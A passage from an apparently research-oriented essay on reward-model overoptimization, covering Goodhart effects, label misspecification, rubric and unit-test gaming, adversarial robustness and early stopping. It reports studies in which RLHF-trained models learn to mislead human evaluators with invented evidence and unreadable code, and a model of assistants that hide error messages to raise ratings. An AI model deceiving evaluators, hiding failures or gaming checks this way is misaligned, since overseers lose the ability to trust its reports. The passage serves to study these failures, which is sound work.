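This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

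Zhang and colleagues therefore created heavy tails artificially by raising the reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This stretches the extreme scores but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-n would still pick the same ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the transformed scores with a KL penalty. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. So in RL, the size of a judge's extreme scores can matter even when its ranking stays the same.

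### Light-tailed errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed noise probably doesn't explain why gold scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error, so they get nearly all of the highest scores.

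Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied a similar effect on questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of both groups are normal, with right answers scoring higher on average but wrong answers varying more. Best-of-n first becomes more accurate as n grows, then less accurate. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

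n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If right answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, this happens at about n = 3,000. If the means differ by only 1, it happens at about n = 7, although the formula is unreliable for such small samples.

Yano and colleagues then used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers per problem for many mathematics and programming problems. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. So these reward models often meet the conditions for a decline, even without heavy tails.

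### What robustness contributes

A value-robust judge cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because no error on a reachable output exceeds ε. In the misfire example, an answer that scored 6 was worth about 0.1 on average. If no error could exceed 1, an answer with that score would be worth at least 5. The bound on errors holds whether or not they depend on quality, so the 2ε limit still applies. A label-robust judge could still have heavy-tailed errors if the labellers do.

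Limiting the scores is easier than limiting the errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. It doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization, because a judge can still give a worthless answer the top score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore studies bounded scores by looking at how many answers score near the maximum, and uses "heavy tail" to mean that many do. Clipping scores can also discard information that matters. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

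Perturbation robustness does not limit the size of the errors, since a stable judge can consistently give wrong scores. Training for stability would remove an error that disappears when someone changes a comma, but it could leave one that affects a whole family of similar answers.

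## What if the judge matches the labels and the labels are wrong?

A policy trained against a judge that exactly matched the labellers' verdicts could still learn to mislead people, because optimization would favour answers that the labellers mistakenly rate highly. This problem, called label misspecification, is a gap between the label standard H and the true value V, and it is the main reason to doubt that robustness would prevent overoptimization.

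OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example in which people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot trying to grasp an object and chose the attempt that looked better. Trained on these choices, the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used two defences against a faulty reward model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They averaged the scores of an ensemble and kept collecting new comparisons as the policy changed, which they found stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Neither defence helps if people approve of the trick, because every new comparison then reinforces its high score. The method also allowed for a 10% chance that a labeller answered at random, which accounts for occasional mistakes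 but not for the consistent labels produced by an illusion that fools nearly everyone.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. This moved H towards V by giving people better information.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured the same effect in language models. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 paid evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

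For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model based on people's verdicts on such arguments. They trained another against a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded a policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked code. For 250 questions per task, the evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them.

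| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators weren't facing harder questions after training. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

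The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's outputs had changed. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed all the evaluators' tests, even though the model had never seen those tests in training.

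Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

The reward models in this experiment surely made errors of their own, so the results do not separate those errors from the evaluators'. But a judge that matched these evaluators exactly would also have scored the trained policies 6 to 14 points higher, as the table shows, even though their correctness barely improved. The size of the effect may differ in other settings, because the models had only 7 billion parameters, the evaluators were not very accurate to begin with, and Wen and colleagues did not test more capable ones.

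### When evaluators see only part of what happened

More time would have helped the evaluators in the reading task, because the answer was in the passage, but it would not help someone who rates a software assistant from a log that leaves out what went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this case mathematically. The evaluator in its model sees some observations, considers which sequences of events could have produced them, and rates the run by its average value across those possibilities.

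With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns this apparent value exactly, so the reward model makes no errors by the evaluator's standard. Averaged over a policy's runs,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest apparent value, but its true value is lower than the best policy's. Compared with the best policy, it must have a larger overestimate, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, a smaller underestimate, which they call *overjustification*, or both. Their proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees.

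One of their examples is an assistant that can hide error messages while installing software. In a version with made-up numbers, a visible failure is worth −1, skipping the installation is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because the user doesn't know about it. If the log shows no output from the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped the installation. The evaluator therefore rates this log −0.4, which is better than the −1 for a visible failure, so an assistant trained on these ratings will hide its errors.

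A more suspicious evaluator would rate silence lower, but suspicion can cause overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator would prefer a short log. If the evaluator suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant gets a higher rating by printing pages of detail to prove it did the work.

Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm information about what a simulated evaluator could see and what it believed. Standard RLHF never found the best policy in their four test cases, while the adjusted version found it in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback had not fully determined the right reward. In the fourth case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the ratings couldn't show how much the evaluator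 minded suppression. The method also needs an accurate account of the evaluator's beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

### How optimization amplifies a labelling mistake

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a formula for how training magnifies such errors. Suppose the reward for an output is

reward = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is its true quality, s is a feature that labellers reward although it doesn't make the output better, and α is the weight on quality. As in the earlier example of a confident tone, a KL penalty of weight λ leads the best policy to weight each output by e^(reward/λ). That weight splits into two factors, so the new probability is proportional to

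old probability × exp(αq/λ) × exp((1 − α)s/λ)

One factor depends on quality and the other on the spurious feature, and reducing λ strengthens both.

In an example with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, two outputs start out equally likely. The first has q = 1 and s = 0, and the second has q = 0.6 and s = 2. The quality factor multiplies the first output's odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, while the spurious factor multiplies the second's by e⁴, or about 55. The second output's share therefore rises from 50% to 96%, and mean quality falls from 0.80 to 0.62.

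Better labels would put more weight on quality. The table shows the mean quality of the trained policy for the same two outputs.

| Weight on quality (α) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The two outputs earn equal rewards when α is 5/6, or about 0.83. Optimizing harder makes the result worse when α is below that level and better when it is above. Training on labels that are 80% about quality can therefore still make the result worse, but a fairly small improvement in the labels can reverse the effect.

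A spurious feature doesn't always lower quality. If it is distributed in the same way among good and bad outputs, its factor cancels out of the calculation for quality, so training makes the feature more common but still raises mean quality. Quality suffers when worse outputs have more of the feature, or when a few of them have it to an extreme degree, since a small λ gives extreme cases most of the weight. Persuasive tricks are likely to be more common in worse outputs, because a model can defend a right answer with real quotations from the passage but may have to invent evidence for a wrong one.

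### Rubrics that leave things out

Labels can also be wrong because the people who set the standard forgot something. Written rubrics make this easy to study, since anyone can read the criteria and see what is missing.

The effect was large in the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with their stronger grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

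About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and 8.6% to criteria that check whether its claims are true or whether it avoids something undesirable. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics are lopsided because listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

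A better grader still helped a lot. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on medical questions and 1.65 on science questions. With the stronger grader, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31, less than half as much in medicine and about a fifth as much in science. Grading errors probably caused some of the remaining decline too, because the reference judges still rejected 15% to 21% of the medical criteria that the stronger grader newly marked as met. The experiment is only a rough guide, since it had one training run per set-up and every judge was a language model, but it suggests that grading errors caused more of the harm than gaps in the rubric.

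The balance may be different elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training for medical consultations raised coverage of the relevant material by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28, to less than half its starting level. This happened in every run and with both model sizes. Without a rubric, judges from two model families preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller decline, so developers who check their results with such a judge may underestimate the damage.

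Researchers have begun to change the label standard by repairing the rubrics. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a rubric score can fall while the total rises, because the policy favours the qualities that most of the criteria cover. They reduced this by comparing answers separately on each quality. They also looked for patterns in overall preferences between answers to find qualities the rubric had missed, and training with those qualities added generally produced better responses. Using overall preferences this way could also bring in the biases of whoever expressed them. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes correcting rubric defects before training begins.

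### Tests that wording cannot fool

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results, come close to a perfectly label-robust judge. Confident comments and flattery don't affect whether a program passes. If the label standard is "passes these tests", H and J are identical, and any remaining error is the difference between passing the tests and doing the job.

That difference can be large. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, each problem had 34 tests on average, but the reward depended on only two. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set and the original model's passed 58.3%. Yet the trained model's program passed every test the human evaluators wrote, while the original model's often failed the first one.

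Tests can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives models problems in real software to fix and runs tests on their solutions. OpenAI created it to address faults in an earlier version. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

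OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, are also broken.

OpenAI was auditing benchmarks, so these figures do not show what would happen if developers trained on the tests. If a test rejects correct solutions, training on it would reward a policy for meeting the test author's unstated expectations instead of solving the problem as described. Making the judge robust to clever wording would not help, because the test result does not depend on wording.

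OpenAI also warned that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training. If so, a test result can be correct about whether a solution works but still be misleading about how well the model solves new problems.

### Is a misled labeller just another vulnerable judge?

Defenders of the adversarial explanation can reply that a person who evaluates answers is also a judge, and that a policy exploits a weakness in that judge when it finds answers the person wrongly approves. On this view, the failure is still a lack of robustness, but in the human part of the system.

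The reply can be made precise when a better labelling process exists. Let H₁ be the verdict of hurried evaluators and H₂ the verdict of people with more time or information. Then

V − J = (V − H₂) + (H₂ − H₁) + (H₁ − J)

The middle term is a judge's error measured against the labels of better-informed labellers, which is how researchers define an adversarial example for a classifier. The reading task fits this description well because its evaluators had three minutes, while groups of three to five people decided the correct answers with no time limit. If we treat those answers as the truth, V − H₂ is zero and all the evaluators' mistakes are counted in the middle term.

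Because labellers can be fooled, developers have reason to test their labellers, as well as their reward models, on optimized outputs, and to search for misleading outputs before an ordinary policy finds them. Developers could train a model to fool the labellers on questions with known answers, then change the instructions, time limits or display until the tricks stop working. The white lines in the robot video were a simple repair of this kind.

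However, deliberate attacks may not resemble the deception that ordinary training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained with RLHF.

Labellers are also harder to correct than reward models. Bukharin and colleagues could train a new reward model after each round of attacks. Labellers may improve with practice, but nobody can retrain them on every new trick, and someone has to know the right answer to correct their mistakes.

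The reply works less well for the other failures. The evaluator who sees a silent log reasons sensibly from the available evidence and needs a better log rather than more resistance to manipulation. A rubric author who leaves out conciseness has not been fooled by any output. We could call these robustness failures too if we counted every gap between a verdict and true value as a vulnerability, but then "robust" would mean value-robust, and the claim that a robust judge prevents overoptimization would again be true by definition.

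So the reply succeeds where people would change their verdict given more time or help, which includes some of the most worrying cases. But it doesn't show that adversarially training the reward model would be enough, because when the labellers are wrong, that training teaches the model to repeat their mistakes more reliably.

### Helping people judge better

If people are part of the judge, developers can use scalable oversight to try to help them reach better verdicts as they review a model's outputs. In debate, one such method, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. If one model invents a quotation from a passage, its opponent can point out that the passage doesn't contain it, and checking that claim takes much less time than reading the whole passage. Developers hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it, which would make honesty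 the better strategy for the models.

In assisted evaluation, a model helps the person inspect an output. It might list possible mistakes, split a long task into parts that are easier to check, or write tests that a faulty program would probably fail. A few tests with large or unusual inputs could have changed the verdict on the programs that passed every test the students wrote. These methods are meant to reduce V − H, while adversarial training of the reward model is meant to reduce H − J.

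Two studies that Wen and colleagues cite offer some support for the idea. According to their titles, debate helps people supervise unreliable experts and leads to more truthful answers. But Wen and colleagues point out that most work on assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters here. Average accuracy on ordinary answers would not show whether assistance still works after a policy has been trained to get past it.

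FAR.AI's warning about exploitable helper models applies here. A policy could learn to make mistakes that the helper model overlooks, or a debater could learn to win with arguments that are hard to answer in the time allowed.

Assistance based only on the visible output cannot reveal an error that the output doesn't show. Lang and colleagues mention mixing cheap evaluations with expensive ones in which people see everything that happened. In the made-up software example, a silent log earned −0.4, an honest error message −1 and a hidden failure, once discovered, −2. If people fully inspect a fraction a of the runs, hiding a failure earns on average

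−0.4(1 − a) − 2a

This is worse than −1 once a exceeds 37.5%. If inspectors instead give a discovered hidden failure a score of −10, inspecting just over 6% of the runs is enough. Developers can therefore remove the incentive to hide errors without checking every run, provided that a full inspection uncovers them. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question the policy about what it did, but researchers do not yet know how to make sure its answers faithfully report the information it has.

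## What does robustness training cost, and how far has it got?

Adversarial training makes a judge harder to fool, but it takes extra computing power and can make the judge less accurate on ordinary inputs. It can also teach the judge to ignore changes that matter. Most of the evidence about these drawbacks comes from image classifiers.

### Why robustness can reduce accuracy

Robustness training needs extra computing power mainly to search for attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with the usual ten-step search takes nine times as much computing power as an ordinary step.

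The loss of accuracy is harder to explain. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which it is unavoidable. Each example belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the class's sign 95% of the time. Each of the many weak features is almost pure noise but correlates very slightly with the class.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a lean of 0.03. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign more than 99% of the time, and an ordinary classifier will rely on it. But an adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change each lean to −0.03, which gives the average the wrong sign more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

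| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the weak features | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Any classifier with 99% accuracy | 99% | At most 19% |
| Any classifier with 96% accuracy | 96% | At most 76% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

The strong feature is wrong on 5% of examples, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of them. By reversing the weak features, the adversary can create the same kind of conflict on the other 95%. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so it still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which gives the 19% figure.

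More data would not remove this trade-off, because the weak features do predict the answer until someone manipulates them. A reward model may face a similar trade-off. Headings, citations and a polite tone might each weakly predict which answer labellers will prefer, and a policy can easily add all of them. A judge that ignored these features would be harder to exploit but would predict ordinary preferences slightly less well.

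Real classifiers also lose accuracy when they are made robust, which *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls a "robustness tax". In 2022, a leading method with provable protection against small perturbations classified 84% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, a level that unprotected classifiers had reached four years earlier. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training data are scarce, and that the benefit shrinks and then reverses as the data grow. This may help explain why some methods for hardening reward models have reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

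*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that the trade-off arises because models use shortcuts that work only in their training environment, and that relying on the causes of the right answer would resolve it. This argument is more about changes of environment than deliberate attacks, and it changes the goal from accuracy on the original data to accuracy that holds up when conditions change. A developer may well prefer the new goal, but a judge trained for it could still do worse on an ordinary test set.

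### Learning to ignore too much

Adversarial training assumes that changes below a certain size never alter the right answer. If that limit is set too high, the classifier learns to ignore changes that do alter it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but overly robust classifiers still classified it as a 3.

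Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, changing each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not make it give a wrong label. Under the guarantee, the original label counted as correct for every altered image, so they looked for changes within the limit that would make people see a different digit. They made 100 altered images automatically and 50 by hand, and had 40 people label a mixture of altered and original images.

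The classifier's labels matched people's labels on only 63% of the automatic images and 12% of the handmade ones, even though it gave the original label to 96% of the automatic images. The robustness proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier's label would stay the same even when the right label had changed.

Robustness training made MNIST classifiers worse at recognising when an altered image had become a different digit. On images altered by up to 0.3 per pixel to which people gave a new label, an unprotected classifier agreed with people 33% of the time, while one trained to resist changes of that size never did. Training against larger perturbations made the problem worse. The ordinary MNIST test set would not reveal it, because the digits are neat and centred and few are borderline cases.

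A better measure of the size of a change to an image is hard to find. If a distance always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the original task.

The same difficulty applies to text. Tamber and colleagues penalize the reward model when an edit raises an answer's score. This is safe when the edits are typos or irrelevant sentences. Their training left out swaps of plausible words. If the penalty also covered such swaps, the reward model could learn to ignore a correction that turns a wrong dose into the right one. To avoid this, developers would need to know which swaps improve an answer, which is much of what they want the reward model to learn.

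### Attacks that also fool people

The standard test on CIFAR-10 allows much smaller changes, of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best accuracy on this test from about 71% to 73.71%, using 500 million mostly synthetic training images. Their classifier got 93.68% of ordinary images right, compared with nearly 100% for the best unprotected classifiers.

They then showed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the classifier to three members of their team and to GPT-4. Based on the answers, they counted 727 images as invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognizable. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier.

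| | All attacked images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated average) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimate of human accuracy is based on only three raters and assumes that people would correctly label every image the classifier got right. The attack was also designed to fool the classifier, so an attack aimed at people might lower their accuracy further. Even so, some of the remaining "errors" of robust classifiers are probably faults in the test. These faults explain only part of the gap, since the classifier was still about 17 points behind people on the valid images.

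Larger training runs alone are unlikely to close the robustness gap between classifiers and people. Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The forecast extrapolates far beyond their data, and a better method could make it irrelevant.

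Invalid images can also appear during training. If an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a deer, adversarial training still labels it "horse", so the classifier learns the wrong answer. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that this happens.

### Could a reward model become too suspicious?

Adv-RM, which trains an attacker against a reward model, runs a similar risk because it automatically marks unusual, high-scoring answers as rejected. An answer can also be unusual because it is better than anything in the training data. If a policy finds an elegant new proof that one reward model rates highly and a second rates very low, Adv-RM could treat the proof as an attack and train the next reward model to prefer a more familiar answer.

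Probably few of the labels in the experiment were wrong, since the gold model ranked the attack below its paired answer on more than 99% of training prompts. A greater danger is that correct labels on unusual answers train the judge to penalize answers for being unusual. The labels could also become less reliable as policies improve and more of their unusual answers are good.

Bukharin and colleagues got worse policies when they used more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs. They attribute this to overfitting, but a judge that had begun to reject good responses because they were novel could produce the same pattern. However, the best gold score rose slightly with Adv-RM, so the judge can't have been rejecting most improvements. But the policies may not have trained long enough to find anything very original.

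Ordinary accuracy is a weak measure of this risk. On RewardBench, Adv-RM raised accuracy from 61.2% to 64.0% on the subtle comparisons in Chat Hard and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning. It lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 96.1% on ordinary chat and barely changed it on safety. Bukharin and colleagues had also used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so it was not a fully independent test. A more direct test would measure whether adversarial training lowers the scores of good answers that look unlike the training data, such as correct proofs by an unfamiliar method, relative to worse but familiar answers.

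### Go as a test case

Experience with Go suggests that adversarial training may not produce a judge that no policy could fool, though developers might accept all these drawbacks if it did.

Amateurs can beat the trained opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games. The opponent gets KataGo to form a loop of stones and then captures the whole loop, because KataGo misjudges how safe such shapes are. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

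In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs. They considered Go a favourable setting because the programs already play far better than people and an attacker can make only legal moves. Resisting opponents is also part of playing well, so robustness and skill don't fundamentally conflict. They trained new opponents against each protected program.

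| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Defender's search steps per move | Opponent's training compute, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-built examples of the attack | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 | – |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they covered. After training on the hand-built positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original opponent. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same loop. KataGo had to learn these variations almost separately, although people find them about equally easy to defend against.

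The defences made attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against the second program won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 steps per move. A different opponent, trained with 26% of the defender's compute, still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps per move.

A reward model faces the same difficulty, because an RL policy adapts to the particular judge that scores it. In Adv-RM, training an attacking policy took no more compute than training an ordinary one. Normal RLHF therefore has enough compute to find serious weaknesses, although it is not specifically aimed at finding undeserved scores.

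Tseng and colleagues think training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it completely. But in their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. They suggest developing ways to find varied attacks with less compute, or updating the program while its opponents are still learning.

### Do larger models become more robust?

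Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models lost gold score more slowly under optimization, so developers might hope that size will eventually solve the problem. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* tested whether size helps, using language models that sorted text into two categories, such as spam and genuine email. The attacks added ten tokens to the end of the text, which should not change the right answer.

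Without adversarial training, larger models were somewhat more robust on average. But changing the random seed, or using a slightly earlier version of the same model, could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

Size helped much more once the researchers trained the models on attacks. They began with 2,000 ordinary examples and added 200 attacked ones per round. On film reviews, a stronger version of the training attack still succeeded about half the time against the smaller models after ten rounds. Its success rate against the larger models fell to about half after three rounds and to less than 20% by the tenth. Training on attacks that used random tokens protected only the larger models against a different attack, which used gradients to choose tokens.

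This is encouraging because a policy will probably find errors that nobody included in training. But these models had at most about a billion parameters, and the larger ones took more compute to train in each round. The attacks were also narrow. A model could learn to ignore a strange ending, but that would not help a judge assess a fluent answer with a mistake in the middle.

Training on far more data does not by itself produce robustness either. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores as a very close match to "a photo of a bedroom". The images they found looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 effective dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Replacing the caption with a meaningless string of letters gave almost the same result. More robust image classifiers accept a narrower range of images, but Salvatore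 and colleagues did not test whether narrowing the range makes a classifier robust.

Defences for language models can also still be broken. FAR.AI's *Research* page lists attacks from 2025 and 2026 that got past safeguards against harmful requests, including multi-layered safeguards.

### Will anyone solve the problem in time?

In March 2023, FAR.AI estimated when researchers would solve adversarial robustness, relative to the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform society.

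| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20% |
| Solved after transformative AI | 45% |
| Never solved | 35% |

FAR.AI described these as subjective. It thought someone might have an unexpected insight, or robustness might improve gradually as models became more capable, since pretraining already helped image classifiers. It also considered it possible that current systems are fragile because they are less intelligent than they seem, in which case truly intelligent ones might be naturally robust. But progress had been limited for a decade, so a solution within the next decade looked unlikely.

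The later evidence is mixed. The new defences in Go failed, but adversarial training improved reward models and worked better in larger language models. This evidence is too imprecise to give a new probability, and the 2023 figures are best read as one research group's judgement at the time.

The estimates also used a low standard. FAR.AI would count robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if the systems stayed permanently vulnerable to tricks that made them give up 10% more resources in a trade. A reward model could meet that standard and still overrate padded or flattering answers enough for a policy to learn to produce them.

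## Could overoptimization be avoided without a robust judge?

Developers may not need a judge that nobody can fool. A judge only has to be accurate on the outputs a policy produces, and developers have some control over those. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, stop training before quality falls, or retrain the judge as the policy changes. People who take this position accept that a hard enough search would defeat any judge available today, and they try to avoid searching that hard.

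### Holding the policy back

The most common restraint is a KL penalty. During training, each answer earns

penalized reward = J − λ log(new probability / original probability)

With λ = 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as before loses 0.69 points. The loss is the same whether the answer is a trick or a real improvement, because the penalty doesn't depend on the answer's quality. The penalty limits how hard the policy can exploit the gaps H − J and V − H, but it doesn't change the gaps themselves.

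The penalty therefore helps against labellers' mistakes as well as the judge's. In the earlier example of a confident tone, training with a strong enough penalty raised true value even though the judge shared the labellers' mistake.

Choosing the penalty's weight is difficult because a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also lower the final gold score, as Coste and colleagues found with a single reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty worked much like early stopping. Heavy-tailed errors would weaken the protection further. Pessimistic reward models are meant to replace this general restraint with a more selective one.

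### Stopping before quality falls

Developers can stop optimizing slightly early or late and still keep most of the gain. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, missing the best distance from the initial policy by 20% in either direction loses 4% of the gain, although going twice as far loses all of it. Noticing that the peak has passed is harder. Regular human ratings would reveal a policy that was exploiting the judge's errors, but not one that was misleading the raters.

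*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) derives an early-stopping method that does not require observing the true reward. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function amounts to a direction in which training pushes them. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is zero, both reward functions rank all policies identically.

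A simplified example shows why true reward can rise and then fall. Suppose training can raise an answer's accuracy from 0 to 1 and its flattery from 0 to 3, with

proxy = accuracy + flattery

true value = accuracy − 0.2 × flattery

The angle between these two directions is about 56°. The fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase accuracy and flattery equally until accuracy reaches its limit, after which only flattery can increase.

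| Stage | Accuracy | Flattery | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| End of training | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |

At first the policy moves exactly in the proxy's direction. Once accuracy hits its limit, the policy has to turn, and it then moves at 45° to the proxy. True value is guaranteed to rise as long as the angle between the policy's movement and the proxy, plus the angle between the proxy and the true reward, stays below 90°. A developer who knew only that the angle between the proxy and the true reward was at most 60° would continue through the first stage, where the total is at most 60°, and stop at the turn, where it could be as high as 105°.

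Stopping there keeps the true value at 0.8. But if the true value had been accuracy *plus* 0.2 × flattery, which is also within 60° of the proxy, the same rule would have stopped training at 1.2, when further training would have reached 1.6. Karwowski and colleagues proved that their method avoids the decline and derived limits on how much reward it can give up.

They also measured how often the decline happens in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent crosses square by square. Each proxy mixed the true reward with a randomly chosen one. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, so the effect was common but far from universal. This rate is weak evidence about language models, whose judges and tasks are not random.

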